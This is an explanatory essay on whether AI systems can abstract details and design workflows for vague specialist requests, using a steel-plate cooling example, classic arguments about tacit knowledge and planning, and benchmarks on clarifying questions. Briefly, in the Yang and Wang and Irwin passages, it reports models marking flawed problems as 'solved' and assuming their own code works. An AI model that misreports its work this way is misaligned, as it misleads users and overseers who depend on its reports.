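# Can AI design workflows for specialised problems? The claims, the evidence and the record of capability forecasts

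## What does it mean to abstract away details and design a workflow?

Specialists rarely receive a complete problem. A client or manager asks for something in a sentence or two, and the specialist has to work out what the request leaves open, which facts matter, and what order to do things in. Most of this work is abstraction and workflow design. Abstraction means leaving out details that do not change the answer enough to matter. A workflow is an ordered set of steps, checks and decision points that leads from a request to a usable result.

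Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can write code and carry out long calculations. People disagree about whether they can also do the work that comes first, which is to take a vague request in a niche field, decide which details matter and plan a sensible sequence of steps. Some engineers and commentators say AI will never do this. Others reply that AI has improved steadily and that many confident claims about its limits have been wrong. Designing a workflow takes several abilities, as a small workshop job shows, but both sides tend to discuss them as one.

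### Cooling a steel plate

Suppose a workshop heats steel plates to 200 °C and asks an engineer how long they must cool before anyone handles them. This is an underspecified task, meaning that its instructions omit something the engineer needs to do it correctly. The engineer asks for the missing details and learns that the plates are 40 mm thick, hang in 20 °C air with both faces exposed, and need only cool to 50 °C.

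*Mathematical Modeling and Error Estimation for the Thermal Dunking Problem* (Guo, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) starts with a full description of what happens when any solid body suddenly meets a fluid at a different temperature. The description includes equations for the fluid's motion, the heat in the fluid and the heat in the solid, plus conditions that join them at the surface. The paper then simplifies this daunting description in stages. The flow usually settles long before the solid has cooled much (in the paper's example of a cylinder, the time scale of the flow is about 300 times shorter), so a steady average can replace the fluctuating heat loss at the surface. If heat also moves through the solid much more easily than it leaves the surface, a single temperature can stand for the whole body. That leaves one equation, simple enough to solve by hand.

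Does the plate qualify? The test is a ratio called the Biot number, hL/k. Here h is the heat transfer coefficient, which measures how fast the air takes heat from each square metre of surface; take 25 W/m²K. L is the characteristic length, the plate's volume divided by its exposed surface, which for a plate with two exposed faces is half the thickness, 0.02 m. The steel's conductivity k is 45 W/mK. So

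Bi = hL/k = 25 × 0.02 / 45 ≈ 0.011

The usual limit is 0.1. Guo and colleagues point out that this is a rough threshold, stated in textbooks with words like "usually", but the plate's value is so far below it that the exact limit doesn't matter here. At 200 °C the middle of the plate is about 1 °C hotter than its faces.

With one temperature T for the whole plate, the heat that leaves the faces must equal the heat that the steel gives up, and this leads to

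T − T_air = (T_start − T_air) × e^(−t/τ), with τ = ρcL/h

The density ρ is 7,850 kg/m³ and the specific heat c is 480 J/kgK, so the time constant τ is about 3,014 seconds, or 50 minutes. For the plate to cool from 200 °C to 50 °C in 20 °C air, the gap between plate and air must shrink from 180 degrees to 30, which takes τ × ln 6, or about 90 minutes. If the workshop is at 35 °C, the gap must shrink from 165 degrees to 15, which takes 120 minutes.

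The engineer has left out the air currents, the length and width of the plate and, more or less, the grade of steel. Glicksman and Lienhard note in *Modeling and Approximation in Heat Transfer*, a 2016 textbook, that the conductivity of steel can vary by a factor of four with its carbon and chromium content. That variation matters little here, because conductivity does not appear in τ, and a quarter of the assumed value would raise the Biot number only to 0.044.

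The heat transfer coefficient, h, needs more care than the steel grade, though a beginner might look up the grade carefully and then copy h from a table. Michigan Tech's *Typical values of the convection heat transfer coefficient* gives 2 to 25 W/m²K for still gases and 25 to 250 for moving gases, so the value of 25 is on the boundary between the two. In a closed room, 10 would be equally plausible, and the wait would then be 225 minutes. Guo and colleagues call a good estimate of h the biggest challenge in using the one-temperature model.

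If the workshop instead cools its plates in oil, with h at about 1,000, the Biot number is 0.44 and the simplification fails. The formula still gives 135 seconds for oil at 20 °C, which looks as plausible as the earlier 90 minutes. The proper conduction equation for a slab gives 143 seconds for the faces and 161 for the middle, and about 13 seconds into the quench the middle is some 30 degrees hotter than the faces. Someone who only wants to pick the plate up can allow for the error by waiting another minute, but the formula is the wrong model for someone worried about warping.

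### From a calculation to a workflow

The sums above take a few minutes. In MIT's *3Q*, an interview about their textbook, Glicksman and Lienhard call detailed analysis "often the least difficult step" in practice, and say that the hard part is how to get started and what to neglect. For the workshop, a sensible sequence of work might look like this:

1. Ask what "cool enough" means, and for whom.
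2. Ask how the plates cool: in air or oil, hanging or lying flat, singly or in a stack, and how hot the room gets in summer.
3. Choose a model.
4. Check that the model applies. If the Biot number is above 0.1, go back to step 3 and use the slab equation.
5. Calculate the time.
6. Put a thermometer on one plate and compare.
7. Correct h, recalculate, and write the instruction that goes on the wall.

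Step 1 is harder than it looks because the right target temperature depends on what happens to the plate next. *“Streets of Fire” revisited*, a study of contact burns at the Arizona Burn Center, cites experiments from 1947 in which second-degree burns took 6 hours at 44 °C, 15 minutes at 50 °C, 5 seconds at 60 °C and 2 seconds at 65 °C. So 50 °C suits a worker who moves the plate in a few seconds, but not one who leans on it all afternoon. The international standard on burns from hot surfaces, ISO (2006), gives burn thresholds but sets no temperature limit, so somebody has to choose one. In 20 °C air, a target of 60 °C would cut the wait to 76 minutes, and 44 °C would lengthen it to 101. If the plate is cooling so that it can be painted, the burn data are irrelevant.

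The answers at step 2 change the result even more. A plate that lies flat on an insulating bench loses heat from only one face, so L doubles and the wait doubles to three hours. Ten plates in a tight stack behave roughly like one plate 400 mm thick. The Biot number rises slightly above 0.1, and the wait is about 15 hours if little heat escapes from the edges.

Step 6 is there because h was a guess. The formula predicts that the plate will be at about 75 °C after an hour in 20 °C air. If the thermometer shows 110 °C instead, h is nearer 14.5 than 25, and the wait is about 155 minutes instead of 90. Even that is probably too short, because part of the heat leaves by radiation, which weakens as the plate cools. Glicksman and Lienhard suggest bounding such an effect by treating the hot object as a perfect radiator. For this plate, the bound is equivalent to an h of about 13 at 200 °C and 7 at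 50 °C. Radiation is therefore too large to ignore, so a careful engineer leaves the thermometer on until the plate reaches 50 °C.

The textbook's general pattern is much the same: state the objective, simplify, justify the simplifications, estimate, ask whether the result is believable, and repeat if it is not. Glicksman and Lienhard warn against following it by rote, and one of their cases shows why. The administration of a Caribbean island wanted an accurate size for the collector of a solar desalination plant. The island needed more fresh water and had plenty of rain. A modest surface for catching rain gave the same result as the much larger solar collector, but calculating the collector's size more precisely would not have revealed this.

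### Four abilities, not one

The dispute about AI conflates at least four abilities, and an assistant could fail the workshop by lacking any one of them. It could fail to notice missing information, and answer "90 minutes" without asking whether the plates hang or lie in a stack. It could fail to choose what to ignore, and send back thirty questions, including ones about the steel grade and the humidity. It could fail to order and check the steps, picking the right formula but never checking the Biot number, or checking it only after the instruction is on the wall. Or it could do all of this correctly but fail to carry out the steps, by getting the logarithm wrong.

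There is evidence that a model can be good at solving valid problems but poor at rejecting impossible ones. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on a set of valid mechanics problems and on pairs of problems in which changing a single value or assumption made one version physically impossible. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 problems in the valid set and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7. Across all 14 models, the two rankings broadly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.70), so skill at solving helps predict skill at rejecting, but not well enough to replace testing it directly. Many of the wrong answers from mid-ranking models used textbook shortcuts where they do not hold, which is the same kind of error as the oil-quench mistake.

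A model can also notice a flaw without acting on it. Three recent models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 attempts. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still marked the original as "solved". Software that read only the status would miss the correction, which an engineer would see in the full reply. Yang and Wang's results apply only indirectly to the workshop, because the problems came from just five families and contained contradictions rather than gaps in a request.

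*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the task differently, into extracting the relevant information, reasoning with knowledge of the field, trading off competing goals, and handling uncertainty. The workshop also has a trade-off if a fan would halve the wait but costs money. The four-part division used here follows the order of the work, which makes it easier to see where a job went wrong.

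### How researchers test this kind of work

*EngiBench* is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Its easiest level has questions like how much energy a drone uses if it draws 200 watts for 30 minutes. Its hardest level has 43 open-ended problems from modelling competitions, similar to designing a delivery drone that balances range, payload and cost. These problems have no single correct answer, so Zhou and colleagues grade responses with a rubric, a list of requirements that a grader marks the work against.

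This reflects the difference between verifiable tasks and judgement tasks. Someone can check the result of a verifiable task quickly and mechanically, as a thermometer checks the cooling time, but only an expert or later events can settle the quality of a judgement task. Judgement tasks include deciding whether 50 °C was the right target and whether the night shift will understand the instruction on the wall. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) compares ways of grading both. Automatic checks by code are cheap and objective, but they can mark down a valid answer in an unexpected form. An AI model with a rubric can grade open-ended work, though people have to calibrate it against human graders. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

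Anthropic also advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good test task. In its example of a flawed task, the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the test looks in one particular place. A test designer would need to fix that omission, although such requests are ordinary in a workshop. Making a benchmark fair therefore tends to remove some of the vagueness that the dispute is about, so a high score on well-specified tasks is only partial evidence of ability on vague ones.

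Many current tests involve agents. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Given the plate job, it might look up values of h, run the calculation, read the thermometer and revise. The model runs within a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic notes that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together. This matters because a harness can contain part of the workflow. For long programming jobs, Anthropic built a harness with three agents, which plan, build and evaluate. The planning agent still has to produce a plan, but Anthropic's engineers decided to plan first and evaluate separately, so they deserve some of the credit for ordering the work.

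A small change in the instructions can affect a model's score. When Yang and Wang replaced the reply option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Claude Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12. But three of the four models they retested this way solved fewer of the valid problems.

### Cannot now, not by a date, never

"AI can't do this" may mean three things. It may mean that today's systems can't do it, which a fair test can settle, though a new model could change the answer a month later. It may be a forecast that AI won't do it by some date, such as the end of 2030. People can score that forecast if they agree beforehand on resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether it came true. Or it may be a never-claim, meaning that AI will never be able to do it. One clear success would refute a never-claim, but establishing one takes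 an argument for a permanent limit, because past failures, however many, don't rule out a later success.

People often switch between these claims, even within a paragraph. If a model uses the one-temperature formula for the oil bath this year, that is evidence about what that model can check now, but weak evidence at best about what models will be able to check in 2030. Optimists do this too. If a model computes the 90 minutes perfectly, that shows it can carry out a step, but it doesn't refute the claim that AI would never think to ask about the stack.

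## Why do some people say AI will never be able to do this?

Most arguments for a permanent limit are older than language models, and several began as explanations, unrelated to AI, of why skilled work is hard to describe, plan or teach. The inference from that difficulty to "AI will never do this" is usually the weak part of the argument.

### Experts know more than they can say

Polanyi (1962) argued in *Tacit Knowing* that intellectual skills are similar to riding a bicycle. A cyclist can keep her balance without knowing how she does it, and may even believe a wrong theory of it. A medical student can learn every symptom from a textbook and still be unable to diagnose anyone before practising at the bedside. Taxonomists need many years of practice to place new specimens among some 800,000 known insects. When the British police made a likeness of a suspect, the witness chose from a file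 of 550 facial features, and the finished picture was still only one clue among several.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, explained this by how attention works. When people attend to a whole, such as a face or a stroke in a ball game, they rely on many details they are not attending to. A player who watches the bat instead of the ball spoils the stroke. A teacher can describe some of the details, but defining anything in the world eventually requires pointing at an example, and the pupil has to work out what the teacher means by pointing.

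In the workshop with the hot steel plates, an experienced engineer might first ask whether the plates hang or lie in a stack. She may not be able to say why she thought of that question first, and a programmer can't write down a rule she can't state. This was a real barrier for conventional software. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) called the challenges of replacing workers in tasks that need adaptability, common sense and creativity "immense", though he noted that computer scientists were already trying to get round them with machines that learn from human examples. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) described AI as "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge", because it learns by example.

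This is a good reply, since Polanyi's own pupils don't get the rules either. They practise on examples, under a teacher's guidance, until they can do it. His argument rules out only machines that need someone to write out the rules, and language models don't need that. A smaller problem remains, because a learner needs examples that show the skill in use. A finished engineering report shows what the engineer calculated but not the twenty questions she thought of and dropped, so a model that learns from finished reports gets little information about how she chose. Records of people at work, or feedback on the model's own attempts, could provide that information, so this problem is a reason to say "not yet" rather than "never".

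### Deciding what to build

In *No Silver Bullet*, a classic software engineering paper, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulty of building software into essence and accident. The essence is working out what the program should do and how its concepts fit together. The accidents are the difficulties of expressing that in a programming language and running it on a real machine. Earlier advances, such as high-level programming languages, had removed accidents. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, removing all of it makes the job 1/(1 − *a*) times faster. A tenfold gain would need *a* to be at least 0.9, and Brooks doubted that it was anywhere near that.

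He thought the hardest single part of building software was "deciding precisely what to build". He said that clients do not know what they want and usually don't know which questions they must answer. He also argued that, even with engineers' help, they cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

Brooks also warned about abstraction. Physicists made great progress by ignoring complications that were not essential to what they were studying, just as the cooling formula can ignore the length of a steel plate. But much of the complexity in software comes from the arbitrary habits of the institutions and systems that the program has to fit, and someone who leaves those out may have left out the problem. A payroll program, for example, has to handle an awkward clause in a union agreement.

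He discussed AI too, and expected no breakthrough from it. The idea of generating a program from a statement of the problem was then almost 40 years old, and he accepted that it worked in a few areas, such as sorting and some differential equations. In those areas, a few parameters describe the problem, and there are many known methods and explicit rules for choosing between them. (The steel plate has all three properties, since a handful of numbers describe it and the Biot number determines which method to use.) He found it hard even to imagine how the technique could extend to ordinary software.

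The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to any use of ordinary language to instruct machines in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). He regarded formal notation as a privilege, because a few simple rules keep out all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native tongues. Greek mathematics, he argued, got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial. The workshop's request, "How long must the plates cool?", illustrates his point because it is good English but doesn't show how much it leaves out.

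Neither Brooks nor Dijkstra gives a reason why only a person could do the deciding. Brooks mainly predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years. He added that building software will always be hard, but that doesn't mean a machine can't do it. His remedy is to build a rough version, show it to the client and revise it, and a machine that can produce rough versions cheaply seems well suited to that. Dijkstra ended on what he called a "gut feeling" that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to make as to use. Language models partly avoid his objection because they accept a request in English and then write the program in a formal language, which keeps the notation and its checks. However, the request is still vague, and the model has to find what is unclear and ask about it.

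### Knowing what is relevant

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most direct case against AI in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Suppose a programmer gives a machine a long list of facts about the workshop. The machine needs a rule for picking out the facts that matter, perhaps "check how the plates are arranged". But that rule applies only in some situations, so the machine needs a second rule for when to use the first, a third for when to use the second, and so on without end. According to Dreyfus, people avoid this regress because they are always in a situation already. They have bodies and purposes and have grown up among shared practices, so some things strike them as relevant before they consult any rule. Someone who has worked near hot metal, for example, doesn't have to work out that the colour of the walls is irrelevant.

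Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, answered this sort of argument without naming Dreyfus. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he asked whether problems with no definite test for a solution and no fixed set of options need some kind of thinking that machines lack. His example was an architect whose client mentions some needs and a budget, "which the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2", according to Simon. No list could cover every structure and material the architect might consider, and Simon's own attempt at one includes ice and camel's hides.

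But the architect never faces the whole problem at once. The word "house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure. The structure brings to mind support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities bring to mind plumbing, heating and electricity. When he gets to the heating, he only has to work out how to keep the inside at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside, given the rate at which heat leaks through the walls. Simon concluded that the small problems are well structured even though the overall problem is not.

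The process Simon proposed alternates between two parts. One solves the small problem at hand. The other recognises familiar features in the current state of the work, retrieves whatever memory associates with them (such as a new constraint, subgoal or option) and changes the problem accordingly. He found the same pattern in an old description of how the British navy designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments took part, each with a fairly definite job. When their requirements turned out to overlap, they settled the compromises at round-table conferences.

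He acknowledged that someone who divides the work this way tends to neglect the connections between the parts, that a later step can undo an earlier one, and that some requirements never come to mind. The order of the steps also changes the result, so an architect who starts with the facade will design a different house from one who starts with the rooms. These are faults of workflow, and even excellent designers commit them, including Frank Lloyd Wright, whose roofs often leaked.

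This answers part of Dreyfus's objection. The second part of Simon's process has to recognise what is relevant, and Dreyfus could fairly ask where that recognition comes from, if not from more rules. Simon had no working system in 1973. He acknowledged that AI programs lacked the very large memory his scheme needed, and that building one might bring unforeseeable difficulties. Language models have since gained something like that memory. Training on enormous amounts of text gives them associations between situations and what tends to matter in them, without anyone writing those associations down as rules.

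So the regress is a permanent obstacle only for programs that run on explicit rules. Dreyfus's argument about bodies and purposes would support the claim that AI will never do this if judging relevance always required a body. That is hard to believe for engineering, because an engineer who has never burned a hand can still learn from published burn data how hot is too hot to touch.

In the same year, two Berkeley professors took a gloomier view of planning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called some problems "wicked", meaning roughly "tricky", and listed ten properties of such problems. One is that nobody can state them definitively. If poverty is a matter of low income, for example, the cause may lie in the economy or in people's skills, and if it lies in skills, the problem includes the schools. Each way of stating the problem points to a different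 solution. The textbook order of work (understand the problem, gather information, then solve it) therefore fails, because nobody knows what information to gather without some idea of the solution. Wicked problems also have no natural stopping point, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

This argument applies to people as much as to AI, because Rittel and Webber were writing about human planners, and if a problem has no definitive solution, people can't find one either. It may also apply to fewer kinds of specialised work than one would think, because they put mechanical engineering design next to chess, among the fields where people can try things out without penalty. A workshop can spoil a plate and try again, but a city can't build a freeway just to see how it works.

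Parts of an ordinary job can still be wicked. The workshop owner wants the plates moved sooner, but the people who handle them want them cooler, and no calculation can settle whose wishes should count for more. An AI system could set out the options and their consequences, but a consultant could do little more than that.

### Niche fields and private knowledge

*Let's talk about LLMs*, a blog post that applies the Brooks essay to language models, complains that people seem to expect these models to take over every field except their own. That is a fair warning about specialists who explain why their field is the exception, but some fields might be exceptions. In *AI and its Limitations in 2026*, the engineer James Trevelyan (2026) gives reasons to think that engineering is one.

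He says AI succeeded at programming because programmers gave away their work. He cites estimates of about 100 billion lines of code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 20 million questions and answers on the help forum Stack Overflow. Code is also very easy to test. A model can write a program, run it and try again if it fails, millions of times, and developers can train the next model on the results.

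Mechanical engineers have nothing like this. Most of them work under confidentiality agreements. Their drawings seldom match what gets built, because factory workers adjust parts that don't fit and record few of the changes. Physical trials cost money and take time, unlike the penalty-free experiments that Rittel and Webber had in mind. Trevelyan sees the same problem in law, where nobody can test millions of draft contracts on judges and a weakness in a single contract may take years to appear. In air conditioning, his own field, he finds that even specialist designers rely on rules of thumb and proprietary software. Public discussion is full of misconceptions, and chatbots repeat them.

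All this supports at most a forecast, which is all Trevelyan offers. He expects that AI will not replace engineers "anytime soon", and admits that he once confidently expected self-driving cars by 2017.

A model doesn't have to learn everything in training. The firm can give it drawings, manuals and fault records, the foreman can answer its questions, and it can run simulations. Training data won't contain the heat transfer coefficient in one particular workshop, but a thermometer on a plate gives a usable estimate.

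One of Trevelyan's own examples partly supports this reply. He asked the chatbot Perplexity what engineering is, and it gave the usual answer about applying science and mathematics. When he asked what recent ethnographic research on engineers had found, it described people who spend most of their time coordinating schedules, monitoring progress, negotiating priorities and arranging finance. Perplexity could give the better answer, but Trevelyan got it because he already knew that the research existed. An AI system that starts from a vague request has to come up with the second question itself.

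He also argues that the ambiguity of words fundamentally limits systems that work with text. In his example, a reliability engineer asks whether a software package can do the reports that management requires. The vendor's specialist says of course it can, meaning that someone can configure it to do them at extra cost. This is a good example of how a request goes wrong, but both people in it are human. They could have avoided the misunderstanding by asking one more question, and a machine could also ask that question.

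The harder case combines private knowledge with the kind of skill Polanyi described. Suppose the night shift always hangs the plates on the left-hand rail, nobody has written down why, and the people who do it can't quite explain it. A new employee would pick up the reason in a few months on the floor. A system that has only documents and a chat window doesn't get that experience. Cameras, sensors and better records could provide it, so the barrier isn't permanent, but it could last a very long time in a small trade where nobody wants to pay for them.

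### Losing track, and not choosing

Working programmers tend to complain about how the models behave. Conrad Irwin's *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software*, published on the blog of the code-editor company Zed in August 2025, describes good engineering as a loop. The engineer forms a mental model of the requirements, writes code, forms a second mental model of what the code actually does, compares the two, and changes either the code or the requirements. In Irwin's experience, language models wrote code well but could not keep the two mental models clear. They assumed their code worked. When a test failed, they guessed whether the fault was in the code or the test, and sometimes they deleted everything and started over.

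Irwin points out that people can move between levels of abstraction, putting the details aside to look at the big picture and then going back into one small piece. In *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It'll Fix Everything*, Nielsen writes that people who use a language model keep adding information in the hope that it will eventually have enough, whereas a person solving a problem keeps revising and simplifying a mental model until the solution appears. If that is right, giving a confused language model more to read, which is the usual remedy, does not help it leave things out.

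Despite the title, Irwin does not claim that the limit is permanent. He calls the weaknesses "hopefully not insurmountable" and keeps people in charge "at least for now". The essay is evidence about the models of mid-2025 and needs rechecking with each new generation. Because the complaint is about behaviour, a tester can check it fairly easily by planting an error in either the code or the test and seeing whether the model repairs the right one.

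A broader version of the complaint is that language models don't really understand anything. Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, replies that nobody asks whether the chess program Stockfish understands chess, since it plays better than any human. The comparison is useful against people who accept that the work is good and still object, but it doesn't answer Irwin, whose point was that the work went wrong.

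By the time of Zed's later post, *On Programming with Agents*, more of the company's programmers were using agents every day, and the complaint had become that language models "automate typing, not thinking" and can't tell people what to build or why. Yet the post also advises programmers to give the agent their ideas and have it draft a plan, with the goal, the constraints and the files involved, before it writes any code. Drafting such a plan is a good part of designing a workflow, so the slogan is too strong. The post's more specific criticism, that agents are poor at detecting uncertainty and tend to push on when the situation is unclear, seems better founded.

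The programmer David Abram, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that language models don't know why a decision is right or wrong, and that "they don't choose". He says the hard part of his job was never typing code but understanding systems, finding baffling bugs, designing architectures that survive heavy load, and making decisions that would save months of pain later.

Abram's claim about choosing could mean two things. If choosing means picking one option over another for a reason, agents already do it when they select a formula or decide which file to open, and the question is how well they do it. If it means having the authority to decide and answering for the result, Abram may be right for as long as people keep that authority to themselves. The last item on Rittel and Webber's list concerns this responsibility. They wrote that the planner "has no right to be wrong", because other people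 live with the consequences. But needing someone else's approval doesn't determine the quality of a design. A junior engineer may be able to design a good procedure without having the authority to approve it.

One reason to expect the human part to remain large, according to Trevelyan, is that engineers depend on the trust of clients, contractors and employees, and work in small communities where news of a breach spreads fast. He estimates that AI had improved overall productivity in software production by only about 10 per cent by mid-2025 and perhaps 15 per cent by mid-2026, because planning, user feedback and client evaluation had gone on as before. By Brooks's arithmetic, eliminating about 13 per cent of the work would produce a gain of 15 per cent. Trevelyan cites no source for his estimates, so they shouldn't carry much weight. Even if they are right, they describe only what AI has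 changed so far, and planning may have stayed the same because firms haven't yet handed it over to AI.

### No known law, and no guarantee

In an essay published in March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, the computer scientist Carlini discusses general arguments that language models' abilities have a ceiling. People often compare the models to towers, which get closer to the Moon as they get taller but will never reach it. Carlini used to believe this. He changed his mind because physical laws explain why towers and hot-air balloons can't reach the Moon, and nobody has found such a law for language models. People have only predicted limits, and the models have already passed some of the limits he predicted himself.

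His vacuum tube example supports a broader point than the one he makes. Early computers ran on these tubes, and physics rules out packing a million of them into a square inch. Then engineers invented the transistor, and the limit on tubes stopped mattering to computers. Similarly, a proof that language models can never plan specialised work would be important, but it would not show that AI can never do it, since researchers could build something else.

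Carlini is just as firm that the lack of a law doesn't mean there is no limit. Training data, computing power or money could run out, or the current design of the models could have a limit that nobody has noticed. Progress can also stop for reasons unrelated to what is possible. The American space programme put people on the Moon within eleven years of NASA's founding, but its share of federal spending then fell by half, and nobody went back for five decades after 1972. Carlini believes that something fundamental will get in the way of exponential improvement, but says he has "no earthly idea" what. His only evidence is that people who scale something up by many orders of magnitude usually run into problems they didn't foresee.

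Carlini is unsure whether the burden of proof falls on those who predict such AI or those who doubt it. He argues that someone who claims a magic box could do everything a human can, only better, has to show that it's possible, and can't just demand proof that it isn't. But he also argues that once researchers have shown a trend across six orders of magnitude and expect it to hold for three more, perhaps the doubter should explain why it won't.

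Part of the problem is that Carlini treats the burden of proof as a single burden, when a forecast that AI will succeed by a given date and a claim that it never will need different kinds of support. If either fails, the other still has to be proved. Someone who says only that progress might stall needs much less support, and Carlini's own hunch is of this kind.

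## Do AI systems notice what a vague request leaves out?

An agent with a gap in its instructions has four options. Suppose the workshop asks how long its steel plates must cool but doesn't say whether they cool in air or in oil. The agent can look for the answer, perhaps in old job sheets, ask the workshop, assume air and say so in its reply, or assume air without saying so. If it does the last, the workshop can't tell whether it noticed the gap.

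### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule helps with the choice between asking and assuming. Let p be the chance that the default assumption is wrong, L the cost of the rework if it is, and c the cost of the question, including the interruption. Asking pays when

p × L > c

Suppose that p is 0.2 for the plates, a wrong guess wastes 4 hours, and a question takes 0.1 hour. Then p × L is 0.8 hours, eight times as long as the question takes, so the agent should ask. With these figures, it should assume air only if it is more than 97.5 per cent sure. The steel grade barely affects the cooling time, so L is close to zero and asking would take more time than it saves.

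The rule is only a first approximation, because the client may not know the answer. It also omits the option of stating the assumption, which takes one sentence and lets the client catch a mistake early, provided they read that sentence before acting on the rest.

Nor does it cover looking for the answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out when an agent should stop searching. Let r be the chance that the answer is on record at all, and s the chance that one search finds it if it is. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

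rs(1 − s)^k / (1 − r + r(1 − s)^k)

If r is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the first look through the job sheets has a 30 per cent chance of success. After three failures, the next look has only an 8 per cent chance, and the agent should probably ask. Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer in the meantime. If several agents share one busy person, each question delays the others, so no agent can work out the best policy by considering only its own task.

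L also changes as the job goes on, because a late answer can't save work that the agent has already done. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by supplying the missing detail at fixed points in a job. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned the goal succeeded on 40 per cent of tasks, where success meant that at least one of three attempts worked. Agents that learned it a tenth of the way through succeeded on 78 per cent, almost as many as agents with complete instructions (80 per cent). Learning it 30 per cent of the way through brought success on 50 per cent of tasks, and by 70 per cent of the way through the answer made no difference. Early on, supplying missing inputs, such as which file to use, helped less than supplying the goal, but it was still worthwhile until about halfway. Some of these groups contained only a handful of cases,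 so the percentages are rough.

### What a gap costs, and what asking recovers

To measure the effect of a missing detail, researchers need a complete version of the task for comparison. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering office work, programming and online tools, and deleted details from them. A language model first identified the details in each task and scored each one for how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one. It ranked them by harm × (1 − guessability), roughly the p × L of the rule.

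The researchers then deleted one or two details from each task and ran agents on the results to see whether the missing details mattered. Of the 285 versions they kept, agents in these trials always failed 121, sometimes failed 94, and never failed the other 70. In one version, an agent has to make a payroll spreadsheet from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, but the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings is missing.

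Five models from late 2025 attempted these tasks, with and without a tool for asking the user. The "user" was another language model, which had the complete instructions and could supply the deleted details. The average success rates, again counting the best of three attempts, were:

| Type of task | Complete | Details deleted | Deleted, but agents could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools | 96% | 44% | 73% |
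| Office work | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Programming | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking questions recovered a little over half of the performance lost to vague requests in tasks with online tools, a third in programming and only a fifth in office work, even though the simulated user had every missing detail and was always willing to answer.

Some of the shortfall came from agents that didn't ask for missing information. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 per cent of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On those with the most damaging gaps, being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's score from 0 to 71 per cent, but Sonnet 4.5's only from 45 to 48. However, an AI judge flagged excessive questions in 38 per cent of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, compared with 8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

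The rest of the shortfall came from poor questions. When the agent asked a question and still failed, the judge usually found that it had asked about the wrong thing.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem separately, using 500 real bug reports from open-source software. GPT-5 rewrote the reports to leave out information such as error messages, steps to reproduce the fault or software versions. The model being tested read the shortened report and asked all its questions at once, and GPT-5, playing the user, answered from the full report. A second model then tried to fix the bug. This second model was always the same, so any difference in the results came from the questions.

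In a test on 250 of the reports, the second model fixed 56 bugs with no questions and 104 with the full report. It fixed 89 when GPT-5 asked questions, an average of 5.1 per bug. With questions from CLARITI, a much smaller model of 8 billion parameters trained for the same study, it fixed 92, about as many as with GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked only 3.0 questions per bug.

The researchers trained the small model by rewarding it for four things: not asking what the report already said, not recycling stock questions, asking what the user could answer, and asking about the kinds of information that most affected success. More than a quarter of its questions were about the error itself, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the number of fixes fell to 61, barely more than with no questions. They suspect that useless exchanges clutter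 the material the second model works from.

Even so, the full report contained answers to only about 37 per cent of the questions from either GPT-5 or CLARITI. The rest were about information that was already in the shortened report or missing from the full one. A reporter who can usefully answer only two of five questions may not reply at all, whereas a simulated user always replies.

These results suggest that developers can train even a small model to ask good questions. Results for *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, also support this. An agent trained with it questioned 86 per cent of vague instructions. When complete instructions were mixed in, it was right about whether a question was needed in 84 per cent of cases. The second figure is more useful, because an agent that questioned every instruction would score 100 per cent on the first.

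### Asking without being told to

In both of the main experiments so far, the setup encouraged the models to ask questions. In Vijayvargiya's, the models that wrote the questions had no other task. Pu and colleagues gave their agents a tool for asking questions and a note that the task "may be missing critical information". A client who knew to add that note would probably supply the missing information instead.

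*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what agents do unprompted. It adapts 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and has seven versions of each. One version is complete. In the others, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. For example, the complete version of one task tells the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal only names the file and lists some restrictions. Five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, were each tested in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

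There was no simulated user, so an agent that asked a question got no reply. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task.

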